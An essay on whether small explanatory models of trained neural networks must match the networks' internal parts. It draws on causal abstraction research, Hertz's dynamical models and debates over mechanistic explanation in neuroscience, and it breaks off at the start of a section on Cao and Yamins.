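# Whether small explanatory models of large learned networks must match their internal structure

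## What does it mean to explain a large network with a small model?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure, rather than from instructions written by a person. Such networks label photographs, play board games and write chatbot replies. Their builders can read every number inside them but usually cannot say how a given answer comes about. To explain a large trained network (the target network, in what follows), researchers look for a much simpler description that agrees with it in some respect. This description, called a small model here, may be a short algorithm, a diagram of a few selected parts or a single equation.

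People disagree about what makes a small model an adequate explanation of a large network. Some think the model's parts must correspond to parts of the network. Others think it is enough that its predictions match what the network does, whatever the model's parts are.

### Inside a trained network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define a network as a chain of functions. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, each later one turns that list into the next, and the last gives a probability for every possible output. Each stage of the chain is a layer. A single entry in a layer's list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies every value in the preceding layer by a number of its own, a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the total is negative, the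 neuron's activation is zero. For a whole layer this comes to

h = max(0, xW + b)

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and h the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The activations change with every input.

Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. The training distribution is the population of inputs, common and rare, from which those examples come. A network can behave quite differently on inputs unlike any in that population, so a small model needs a stated scope, meaning the range of inputs and conditions over which it is supposed to hold.

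Most present language models are transformers, which add attention heads to the ordinary layers of a network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens, then adds a mix of their contents, weighted accordingly, to that token's list. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the heads usually route and combine information across the text, while the ordinary layers between them transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

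A direction in a network's activation space is sometimes a more convenient part to study than a single neuron. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons fix a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. The point's position along the direction is a single number, which may track something recognisable, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone. Researchers turned to directions because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field misread this early evidence and that most neurons can be understood as they are. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.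 Because this disagreement is unsettled, requiring a small model to match "the parts of the network" leaves open which parts it must match.

### Why a useful account leaves things out

The target network is already an exact account of its own behaviour, which raises the question of why anyone would want another. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from this question. Anyone with a full list of the network's weights and elementary operations can compute what it will do with a photograph, but nobody can tell from the list how it separates cats from dogs. The list doesn't show which weights decide the case and which never matter.

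Lillicrap and Kording think the list lacks compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks trained on rich domains are more like Go than tic-tac-toe, because most of what such a network stores comes from a complicated world. They accept, though, that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks.

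*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's measure of understanding, which is based on compression. If two people retain the same amount of information about a subject, the one who can generate more further information from it understands the subject better. Understanding in this sense involves emphasising some information over the rest, so omitting detail is most of the point of a small model rather than a defect. However, the measure counts only what a person can generate. It does not require the retained information to resemble anything inside the subject, so it does not determine which omissions are harmless.

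Small models of networks come in several kinds:

- a short algorithm, written as a few steps that a person could carry out by hand;
- a circuit, which is a selection of the network's own heads, layers or directions together with the connections between them;
- a readable substitute for a layer, such as a transcoder, which imitates the layer's output while using few active units at a time;
- a rule fitted to outputs, which predicts the network's answers from its inputs without any look inside;
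- a law relating a few measured quantities, in the way that temperature and pressure describe a gas without following its atoms.

A circuit consists of pieces of the target network, so the question of correspondence applies mainly to the claim that those pieces produce the behavior being explained, and hardly to the individual pieces. A law relating measured quantities may contain nothing that corresponds to a neuron or attention head. A standard that covers both must specify what kind of agreement with the network is required.

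### Three grades of match

One small task can illustrate the distinctions. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. So the answer is "yes" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "no" for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have long used versions of this task because it requires comparing two relations, not just two objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons and most other primates tested so far have not.

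The same three philosophers describe two procedures for the task, M and M\*. M records whether the first two objects are the same, records whether the last two are the same, and answers yes if the two records agree. M\* also records whether the first two objects are the same, but doesn't use that record. It works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step, records it, and copies it to the output.

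| Input | M's answer | M\*'s answer | M's answer after reversing its record of the first pair | M\*'s answer after the same change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A, A, B, C | no | no | yes | no |
| A, B, C, C | no | no | yes | no |
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two systems have output agreement when they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. Such agreement does not establish what happens inside them. M and M\* agree on every possible input, so if a target network solves the task without error, they are equally good small models of it by this standard. No test of the network's answers could show that one is better, even though at most one of them can be right about a record that the network computes and then ignores.

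Barez and colleagues call a study of a network behavioural if it treats the network as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. A mechanistic study examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. Their argument for looking inside depends on the gap between M and M\*. Two networks may give identical outputs on a test even though one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

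The last two columns of the table come from an intervention, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system run. Interventional agreement holds when corresponding interventions on the small model and the target network have corresponding effects. Testing it requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal states into the small model's variables, to determine which interventions correspond. The formal theory of this kind of agreement is called causal abstraction. Output agreement and interventional agreement are both forms of consequence match, which compares what follows in the small model with what happens in the network.

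Structural match asks for more. Each part of the small model, and each dependence between its parts, must correspond to something in the target network. Geiger and his co-authors wire up a tiny network by hand that meets this standard for M, a simplified version of an example in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Four input neurons each carry a 0 or a 1, standing for two sorts of object. The next layer has four neurons with the activations

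max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the first two objects are 0 and 1, the first two of these neurons hold 0 and 1. If both objects are 1, the two neurons hold 0 and 0. They hold equal values exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to M's first record. The other two neurons do the same for the second pair. The network also has another layer of four neurons that corresponds to nothing in M. Structural match permits this because it requires the parts of the small model to have counterparts in the network, but not the reverse.

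Engineers can also build the structure into the network. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network that applies the same trained equality component three times, once to each of two pairs and then once to the two results.

M\* shows that a small model can agree with a larger one under interventions without matching its structure. If M\*'s idle record stands in for M's first record, the table shows that the models disagree, because reversing M's first record changes the answer and reversing M\*'s idle record does not. An analyst who may also replace M\*'s rules can restore the agreement. To imitate M with its first record set to "same", the analyst fixes M\*'s idle record at "same" and replaces the rule for its final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. A suitable replacement exists for every intervention on M. Yet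 M\* has no record of whether the second pair matches. An analyst can work this out by comparing M\*'s two records, which agree exactly when the second pair matches, but no step of M\* makes that comparison.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) are inclined to say that M\* carries out M in a minimal sense, because the translation gives full control over M\* in M's terms. They grant that many people will feel strongly that it does not, and they attribute this feeling to a sense of what makes a good explanation.

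### The grades applied to a trained network

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-wired one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the pairs task until it made no errors, even on objects that were not in its training data. They compared it with three candidate algorithms. The first was M. The second recorded only whether the first pair matched, and the third recorded only the identity of the first object. Both left the rest of the computation to the final step. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them.

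The team ran the network on two inputs, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. For instance, M's record for the first pair in (A, B, C, C) is "different". Copying that record into a run on (A, A, B, B) changes M's answer from yes to no, and the network's answer should change as well. Because the relevant values might lie along directions rather than in single neurons, the team used an optimisation procedure to find the directions that gave the best agreement.

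Agreement reached 100 per cent for M in the network's first layer, but never rose above 55 per cent for the algorithm that stores the first object, where chance is 50. When alignments for M were restricted to whole neurons instead of directions, agreement was 73 per cent at best. These figures are the best of several runs, on the same data that the team used to find the directions, so they somewhat overstate the agreement, but not by enough to explain the difference between the candidates.

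The interventions ruled out a rival, but the 100 per cent result does not settle how much detail the small model should contain. The algorithm that records only the first pair's relation reached 99 per cent, unsurprisingly, since it is M with one record left out. M also describes only one stage of this network's processing. By the third layer, agreement with M had fallen to about chance, presumably because the network had by then merged the two judgements into an answer.

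Such tests are also both behavioural and mechanistic, because the researcher changes something inside the network and then observes its outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the dichotomy between behavioural and mechanistic study misleading, partly for this reason and partly because patterns of error and odd behaviour in edge cases are also evidence about mechanisms. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, a structural match is always a match with parts that somebody has chosen for a purpose.

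### Which grade does an explanation need?

Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what anyone could want beyond interventional agreement when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, but researchers seldom study a case that narrow. For example, if a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using M, and her judgement of sameness covers any objects she can tell apart, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. That prediction is reliable only if M corresponds to values that the child's own processing uses. A translation as contrived as the one from M\* to M would give little reason to predict how she would do with arrows.

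The choice of standard also matters for what laboratories work on. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to near-term safety work and to descriptions at different levels of abstraction.

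Everyone in this dispute accepts that structural match is worth having. They disagree about whether an explanation fails without it, or whether it matters only as a reason to expect the other kinds of agreement to hold on untested inputs and interventions.

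## Can a model be right about a system while sharing none of its parts?

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz thought that a description can be right about a thing without sharing any of its parts. His view, set out in *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), bears on the dispute over explaining networks because he asked only for a consequence match and defined that match precisely enough to prove things about it.

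### Images and their consequences

Hertz, in *Die Prinzipien der Mechanik* (1910, second German edition), says that people want knowledge of nature so that they can foresee events and decide what to do now. To that end they form inner images, or symbols, of outside things, so that what follows from an image in thought is itself an image of what follows from the thing in nature. Suppose an astronomer represents a planet by a few numbers and calculates next month's numbers from today's. The image is satisfactory if the calculated numbers represent where the planet is next month.

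The requirement is easy to write in modern notation. Let E be the rule that assigns an image to each state s of the thing, N the change that nature brings about over some period, and T the matching step of reasoning. Then, for every state,

T(E(s)) = E(N(s)).

Reasoning from an image of the present gives the same result as waiting to see what happens and then forming an image of it. E serves as an alignment map.

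Hertz adds that images let us work out quickly what would take a long time in the outside world, or would happen there only if we intervened. His requirement is therefore stronger than agreement with past observations, because it also covers the results of intervening. He does not require an image to agree with the thing in any other respect, and he holds that we have no way to find out whether it does.

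Different images of the same thing can meet the requirement, so Hertz gives three tests for choosing among them. An image is permissible (*zulässig*) if it does not contradict the laws of thought. It is correct (*richtig*) if its essential relations do not contradict the relations of the things, which amounts to meeting the requirement above. Of two permissible and correct images, the more appropriate (*zweckmäßig*) is the one that captures more of the object's essential relations or, if they capture equally many, the one with fewer superfluous relations. Hertz thought that we can settle permissibility once and for all, but correctness only as far as present experience goes. He expected people to differ on appropriateness and thought the best images would emerge only from trying out many. Simplicity comes last in this order, so a description of a network that predicts wrongly fails, however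 short it is.

Hertz illustrated superfluous relations with a piece of iron lying on a table, an example Hüttemann discusses in *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*. According to ordinary mechanics, every other atom in the universe attracts every atom of the iron, and magnetic, electric and molecular forces act on it as well. Some of these forces could tear the iron apart, but they all cancel and it stays where it is. Hertz accepted that this prediction is correct, but objected that the image contains a thousand causes of motion when nothing moves.

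In lectures he gave in 1884, Hertz considered the diameter of a gas atom. Physicists may not be entitled to speak of such a diameter literally, but it lets them relate four measurable properties of the gas: how well it conducts heat, its internal friction, its response to an electric field and how strongly it bends light. Hüttemann reads Hertz as saying that the relation among these properties can be true or false, while our minds supply the diameter, which is neither. On this reading, a model can need a quantity to make its predictions even if that quantity corresponds to no part of the system.

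### The definition of a dynamical model

In the main text of the book, Hertz turns the general requirement into a definition for mechanics. For him, a system is a collection of points with mass and the connections between them, such as rigid rods. Coordinates are numbers that fix where all the points are. A connection rules out some combinations of coordinates, and an equation of condition specifies which remain possible.

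In section 418, Hertz calls one system a dynamical model of another if it is possible to choose coordinates for the two so that:

1. both systems have the same number of coordinates;
2. once the coordinates are suitably paired, the same equations of condition hold in both;
3. with that pairing, the expression for the size of a displacement is the same in both.

The size of a displacement measures how far the system as a whole has moved. Hertz defines it as an average over all the mass in the system, so heavy points count for more than light ones. As Eisenthal explains in *Models and Multiplicities*, this amounts to

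m ds² = Σ mᵢ(dxᵢ² + dyᵢ² + dzᵢ²),

where ds is a very small displacement of the whole system, m is the total mass and the sum runs over the individual points. The formula matters because of the single law on which Hertz builds his mechanics. A free system, one that nothing outside acts upon, moves at constant speed along the straightest path that its connections allow. Which path is straightest depends on how one measures distance, and here the masses determine the measure.

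Hertz's theorem in section 424 states that if two systems satisfy all three conditions and are in corresponding states at one time, they are in corresponding states at all times. States correspond when the paired coordinates have equal values and are changing at equal rates. The proof is that the equations of condition, the expression for displacement and the starting values determine the whole future course of the coordinates, regardless of how the positions of the individual masses depend on those coordinates.

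Hertz concludes that predicting a system's motion requires only a model of it, which may be much simpler than the system. He also points out that the system is equally a model of its model. Infinitely many systems, physically quite different from one another, can be models of the same system. In section 428 he connects the definition to his introduction by stating that a dynamical model is related to its system exactly as our mental images are related to things.

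### Dumbbells and oscillators

Eisenthal's simplest case is a dumbbell, meaning two point masses joined by a rigid rod. Three coordinates for each point make six. The rod supplies one equation of condition,

(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)² = l²,

where l is its length. That leaves five degrees of freedom, or ways in which the system can vary independently. Five better-chosen coordinates describe them directly: X, Y and Z for the centre of mass, and two angles θ and φ for the direction of the rod. These can all vary freely, so no equation of condition is needed any more.

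For another dumbbell described in the same way, only the displacement remains to be compared. With masses m₁ and m₂ it works out as

ds² = dX² + dY² + dZ² + k²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²), where k² = m₁m₂l² / (m₁ + m₂)².

Two dumbbells are dynamical models of each other if they have the same radius of gyration, k. Doubling both masses leaves k unchanged. Eisenthal gives a symmetrical and an asymmetrical dumbbell as an example of two systems that each have five degrees of freedom but are not models of each other. This is right if the rods have the same length l, since k² is l²/4 for equal masses and 3l²/16 for masses in the ratio 1:3. But lengthening the asymmetrical dumbbell's rod by about 15 per cent makes the two values equal. The dumbbells' centres of mass and directions then move in exactly the same way, even though their mass ratios and rod lengths differ.

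Dumbbells at least resemble each other. Eisenthal's other example is a pendulum, a weight on a spring and a vibrating string, which physicists can all describe by a single coordinate q that obeys

d²q/dt² = −ω²q.

The number ω sets how fast the motion repeats. For the weight on the spring, ω² is the stiffness of the spring divided by the mass of the weight. For the pendulum, it is the strength of gravity divided by the length. A pendulum of the right length will show where the weight on the spring is at every moment, even though it contains no spring. Philosophers who hold that explaining something means describing its mechanism would deny that the pendulum explains the spring, but Hertz's definition concerns only whether the pendulum is right about the motion.

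The example holds only if the three systems repeat at the same rate, the pendulum's swings are small, and the string vibrates in its simplest pattern. A real string can vibrate in many patterns at once, and each pattern needs its own coordinate, so a single pendulum cannot represent them all.

### How much a dynamical model can leave out

Hertz remarked that a model may be much simpler than its system, but the string example points to a limit. A dynamical model can have far fewer masses than the system, but it cannot have fewer degrees of freedom, because the first two conditions in the definition fix that number.

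If we treat a stone as perfectly rigid, it has six degrees of freedom however many atoms it contains, three for its position and three for its orientation. Four point masses joined by six light rods also have six. With suitable distances between them, the masses give the same expression for displacement as the stone, so they are a dynamical model of it. The model replaces an enormous number of masses with four, but it cannot use fewer than six coordinates.

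Hertz's definition of a dynamical model excludes a law that relates a gas's temperature to its pressure, though such a law is one of the most useful small models in physics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. If they move as free points, no connections tie their coordinates together, so every dynamical model of the gas needs three coordinates per molecule, just as the gas does.

Ludwig Wittgenstein referred to Hertz's dynamical models in the *Tractatus*, where he wrote that a proposition must contain as many distinctions as the situation it represents. He compared this relation to the one between a symphony, its score and a gramophone record, which look nothing alike but can each be derived from the others by a rule. In mechanics, Eisenthal takes this shared "multiplicity" to be the number and type of a system's degrees of freedom. On that reading, a model that shares none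 of a system's parts must still preserve every way the system can vary.

By analogy, a small model of a network layer would need 1,000 variables to meet Hertz's standard if the layer's 1,000 neuron activations could all vary independently. It could have fewer only if the weights or the range of inputs restricted the activations to a smaller set of combinations, as the rod of a dumbbell restricts the positions of its two ends. Models that meet this standard therefore compress less than Hertz's remark about simplicity suggests.

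In practice Hertz was willing to simplify much more drastically. Eisenthal (2018), in *Mechanics without Mechanisms*, cites sections 327 to 330 of the book, where Hertz observes that the connections between visible bodies hold only approximately. Hertz says that the ultimate connections must lie among the atoms, and that we do not know them. Even if we did, we could not use them, because we can master a problem only if it has very few variables. A physicist may apply the law to whatever equations of condition experience supports, without asking whether deeper connections lie behind them.

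The physicist decides to treat the stone as rigid before applying the definition, and the four-point model is then exact for the rigid stone. Hertz's theorem does not measure the error this decision introduces. It also does not establish when many detailed states can be grouped into a few without error, which is a separate mathematical question.

The same example shows which interventions a dynamical model covers. The theorem applies whenever the two systems start in corresponding states, however they got there. If someone sets the stone and the four-point model spinning in a new way, with the same values for the paired coordinates and their rates, they will again move alike. But a hammer blow may crack the stone, and its pieces can then move separately. The model can't represent this because rigid rods hold its four masses together.

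### What observation can and cannot reveal

In section 426, Hertz argues that nobody can learn more about a free system's connections from its natural motions alone than a model of the system contains. If several systems are models of one another, an observer who can see only their paired coordinates cannot tell them apart, however much they differ in the number of their material points and the connections between those points.

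This conclusion holds only for someone who relies on observed motion "without direct determination" of the system's masses. A person who could weigh the masses might learn more. In the next section, he replaces this condition with the assumption that nature may contain hypothetical masses besides those we can weigh on a balance. In that case, it is impossible to get further than a model, and we could not know whether the systems of our mechanics agree with those of nature in any respect except that they are models of each other.

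Researchers who work on a trained network are usually better placed than Hertz's observer. They can read every weight and record every activation, which is comparable to weighing every mass, and they have no reason to suspect that there are other quantities they cannot measure. His argument from ignorance therefore does not apply unchanged to networks. This is an inference from the condition in section 426, and Hertz did not consider it.

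The inference removes one reason for being content with a consequence match, that nobody could ever establish more. His other reason, that images need no further agreement with things to serve their purpose, is unaffected. The inference also depends on access. Someone who can only type questions into a company's chatbot is in much the same position as the observer who sees only the paired coordinates.

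### Did Hertz believe in his hidden masses?

Hertz needed hypothetical masses because his law covers only free systems, and most visible bodies do not appear to be free. Planets move in curves, and springs pull weights back. Ordinary mechanics explains this with forces. Hertz supposed instead that the visible masses are connected to others that we cannot perceive and that obey the same law. Eisenthal illustrates this with a closed box that has a spinning gyroscope fixed inside it. The box resists certain changes in its motion as though an outside force were acting on it, but the cause is the moving mass inside. The pendulum, the spring and the string need hidden masses too. Something pulls each back towards the middle, so none is a complete system by Hertz's standard, and the equation they share describes only their visible motion.

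The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach admired Hertz's book but thought this part of it far-fetched. Preston (2008), in *Mach and Hertz's mechanics*, recounts Mach's example. When a body moves in a circle at constant speed, physicists usually say that a force pulls it towards the centre. On Hertz's principles, they could say instead that a rigid rod, twice as long as the radius, joins the body to an equal but invisible one moving the opposite way on the far side of the circle. Mach called such constructions "fantastic" fictions and described the hidden masses as "occult". Ludwig Boltzmann, another leading physicist of the time, tried hard to devise plausible hidden mechanisms but did not succeed.

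Eisenthal replies that these critics mistook the purpose of the hidden masses. They were looking for a proposal about what the world is made of, in particular about the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light and electricity. He argues that once we allow for hidden masses of any kind, we have to give up hope of knowing what a system is made of, and mechanics can give us only a dynamical model. He cites an 1891 letter in which Hertz denied that he had been working on the motion of the ether. He also cites Hertz's statement that Maxwell's theory is simply Maxwell's system of equations, so that any theory leading to the same equations is a form of it.

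Hertz's wording supports both sides. When he introduces the hidden masses he uses the verb *hinzudichten*, which means to add by invention. On the same page he writes that, through Maxwell's work, the conjecture that electrical forces are the effect of hidden masses in motion has almost become a conviction. Eisenthal concedes that Hertz probably still felt that contact between bodies would ultimately account for forces acting at a distance. Jesper Lützen's *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* (2005) combines the two positions. Lützen says Hertz regarded theories as images and not as the true design behind the phenomena, but he also says, in a passage Eisenthal quotes, that the sole aim of Hertz's book was to prepare the ground for a model of the ether.

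Hüttemann gives a more realist reading. He argues that Hertz never thought science would end up with several equally good images, since he expected a "decisive battle" between his own mechanics and ordinary mechanics and wrote that only one of them could be correct. Hüttemann also thinks that Hertz took the fundamental equations of a correct theory to represent nature. But this evidence is compatible with requiring only that a model's consequences match the system's, because experiments were to decide the battle. Ordinary mechanics, as Hertz described it, treats certain accelerations as exact and fixed distances as approximate, while his own mechanics does the reverse, so precise enough measurements could favour one or the other. Hertz probably did believe that hidden masses lay behind electrical forces, but neither his definition of a model nor his theorem depends on that belief.

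Mach objected to Hertz's models because they added parts that nobody could check, not because they lacked parts corresponding to those of the real system. He thought the essential thing was the equations for how the motions of masses depend on one another. Hertz's answer was that visible bodies on their own do not follow regular laws, so every image of nature has to add something, and more mass is at least a familiar kind of thing to add. Preston doubts that it is familiar enough. He questions whether there could be masses exactly like visible ones except that no one can ever observe them, and he concludes that they raise worse problems than the forces they were supposed to replace.

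## Why do some philosophers require a model's parts to match the system's?

Some philosophers hold that an explanation must describe the parts that produce a phenomenon, what each part does and how the parts fit together. They would deny that Hertz's pendulum explains the weight on a spring. The best-known statement of this view concerns neuroscience, where researchers also have to decide whether an equation that fits a complicated network explains anything.

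### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a test they call model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. A model explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions:

- its variables stand for components of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, or for the activities, properties or organisation of those components;
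- the dependencies between its variables stand for causal relations between the components.

Together, these conditions require the model's structure to match the system's. A model that doesn't meet them may still describe or predict the system's behavior, but in Kaplan and Craver's view it doesn't explain that behavior.

One of their cases is an equation for finger movements, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model. People who wag their two index fingers alternately, faster and faster, suddenly switch at some speed to moving them in step. The equation's only variable is φ, the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 when they move in step and π when they alternate:

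dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Near φ = π, a small deviation grows at the rate a − 4b, so alternation is stable while b/a is above 1/4 and breaks down below that. The equation reproduces the switch, but φ is a feature of the behaviour, not a part of the brain or the muscles, and researchers choose a and b to fit that behaviour. Kaplan and Craver therefore consider the equation a compact description.

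Their argument rests on a theory of causation that *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) traces to the philosopher James Woodward. On this theory, an explanation cites factors that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm. Fit to data alone cannot distinguish the barometer from the storm's causes. A doctor also could not use the finger equation to predict what will happen if an injury damages a particular nerve, because nothing in the equation represents a nerve.

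The textbook account of a nerve impulse does better. Sodium channels in the cell's membrane open and let sodium ions in, which raises the voltage. Potassium channels then open and let potassium ions out, which lowers it again. Someone who knows this can work out that a drug that blocks potassium channels will slow the cell's return to rest.

This argument directly supports interventional agreement. It supports part-by-part matching only if the changes that matter are to individual parts, as they are for a surgeon or for an engineer who deletes one attention head.

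It is less clear how much of a model must map onto the system. Ross quotes a relaxed version of the requirement from another paper that Kaplan published in 2011. This version requires only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable component and that at least one causal dependency have a counterpart. Even M\*, the procedure with the idle record, would meet that standard as a model of the hand-wired network for the pairs task. Its record of the first pair corresponds to two neurons and, like them, depends on the first two objects, although M\* gets the role of that record wrong. But Kaplan also claims that an explanation improves as the model includes more relevant detail about the mechanism, so M would still explain the network better than M\*.

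### When the omitted details make no difference

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that not all models explain by sharing features with their targets. They argue that some explain because we can show why a whole class of systems will behave alike on a large scale, despite their differences in detail. A minimal model is a very simple member of such a class.

Their example from physics is the lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Particles sit on a triangular grid, and at each time step every particle moves one grid point in one of six directions. When two meet head-on, they leave along a different line of the grid, and the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same. Real fluids don't work like this, but the particles, averaged over many grid points, flow around an obstacle much as water does. At low speeds, their average density and velocity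 approximately obey the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow.

The usual way to show that details don't matter is to simplify a system repeatedly. Each point in an abstract space represents a possible system, and each step replaces a system with a coarser description of itself. Repeated steps may lead to a fixed point, a description that further steps don't change. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences.

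A small example comes from probability theory. If a source produces random numbers with an average of zero and a finite variance, adding two independent draws and dividing by √2 gives a draw from a new source with the same variance. This step changes nothing if the original source already follows a bell curve. For any other such source, repeating the step brings the distribution towards the bell curve with the same variance. The proof shows why no other detail of the original source affects this limit.

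Batterman and Rice want an explanation to show why the omitted details are irrelevant, why the remaining features are necessary, and why such different systems share them. For fluids, the remaining features are that particles affect only their neighbours, that collisions conserve particle number and momentum, and that the flow has no preferred direction. The last feature rules out some lattices, such as a square grid with only four directions of motion, because the large-scale flow would depend on the grid's orientation.

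Critics can object that water and the lattice gas share all three remaining features, so perhaps the model explains because it shares them, and the demonstration merely justifies leaving out the rest. Batterman and Rice reply that the list explains little by itself, because we still need to know why these features suffice. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* avoids part of this dispute by arguing that an idealised model is justified when it is in the same universality class as the real system, without defending a particular theory of explanation. Even if the critics are right, conservation and symmetry belong to the whole collection of particles, so a model that maps onto them still doesn't match the fluid part by part.

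On this account, a formula that fits the relation between a network's size and its error would count as an explanation only if someone could also show why the particular weights make no difference. Whether trained networks fall into classes of this kind is an empirical question.

### One equation for many kinds of neuron

Ross argues that neuroscience already has an explanation of this type. In 1948 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin injected currents into single nerve cells from crabs and sorted the cells by their response. Class I cells fire very slowly at low currents and speed up smoothly as the current rises. Class II cells start firing abruptly at a higher current, and their rate changes little as the current rises further.

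Researchers have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, the rat hippocampus and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in molecular make-up. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel. A list of one cell's channels therefore cannot explain why all these cells fire in the same way.

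In 1986 the mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of an explanation. The approach Ross describes has three steps:

1. Take a detailed model of a class I neuron and sort its variables into the membrane voltage, the factors that drive it up and the factors that bring it back down.
2. The factors that drive the voltage up change very fast, so replace them with the values they quickly approach. Two variables remain.
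3. In every such model, raising the current makes the resting state vanish in the same way and leaves a closed loop of continuous firing. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns every model with this transition into one equation,

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r.

Here θ is a position on a circle, θ′ is how fast θ changes, and r represents the input current. If r is negative, θ settles at a resting point. If r is positive, θ keeps going round, and each lap represents one firing of the cell.

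The equation also gives the firing rate. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns it into x′ = x² + r, and x takes a time of π/√r to run from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is one full lap of θ. The rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero and doubles when r quadruples. This pattern defines class I, at least near the threshold where firing begins, which is the regime the equation describes.

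Neither quantity in this canonical model stands for a component. The input r comes from outside the cell, and θ describes the state of the whole cell. Craver has elsewhere called models that link only inputs to outputs "complete black boxes". Ross accepts that the equation alone could be seen as only a description. She thinks the explanation is the equation together with its derivation, which shows why cells with such different channels all behave as the equation describes.

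Ross borrows from Batterman a distinction between asking why one rat neuron fires as it does and asking why many different neurons fire alike. A mechanism can answer the first question, but its details get in the way of answering the second. Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern in other systems is "merely suggestive" and does nothing to explain the original phenomenon, but Ross treats the shared pattern as the phenomenon to be explained. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, likewise argues that some work in computational neuroscience does not fit the mapping requirement.

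### Do mechanists have to want every detail?

A mechanist can reply that the canonical model is still a very abstract description of a mechanism. Its derivation starts from models of real channels and groups the channels by what they do. Every class I cell has something that drives its voltage up quickly and something that brings it back more slowly, and θ tracks the cell's progress through that cycle. Ross agrees that the model must bear some relation to real neurons, but she sees no straightforward change to 3M that would capture that relation. The relaxed version of 3M doesn't help, because it still requires at least one variable to correspond to a component.

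The reply is stronger as a defence of causal explanation than of 3M, because an explanation can be about causes without listing parts. Sullivan (2019) is unconvinced by the usual reasons for thinking that explanations of universality are noncausal because they leave out irrelevant causal detail.

Critics also took the mechanists to mean that every added detail makes a model better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this. He points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

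Craver and Kaplan (2020) say that we always explain a contrast, namely why P happened rather than P′. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) quotes their definition of a complete mechanism for such a contrast as one that contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to it. By this definition, adding detail improves the explanation if and only if the detail is relevant.

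This answer moves the mechanists much closer to Batterman and Rice. If we ask why class I cells start firing slowly whereas class II cells start abruptly, the complete mechanism leaves out any channel differences among class I cells that don't affect this contrast, as the canonical model does. The two camps still disagree about whether showing that a detail is irrelevant is part of the explanation or only a reason to trust a shorter list of causes. The mechanists' answer also depends on knowing which factors are relevant, and finding them is most of the work for a network with billions of weights.

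### Models that run, and individuals that differ

Cao and Yamins want to keep the mapping requirement but change what has to map. They call their standard 3M++. They ask whether an artificial network can explain how the primate brain recognises objects, so the trained network is their model and the brain is their target. The standard could also apply when the network is the target.

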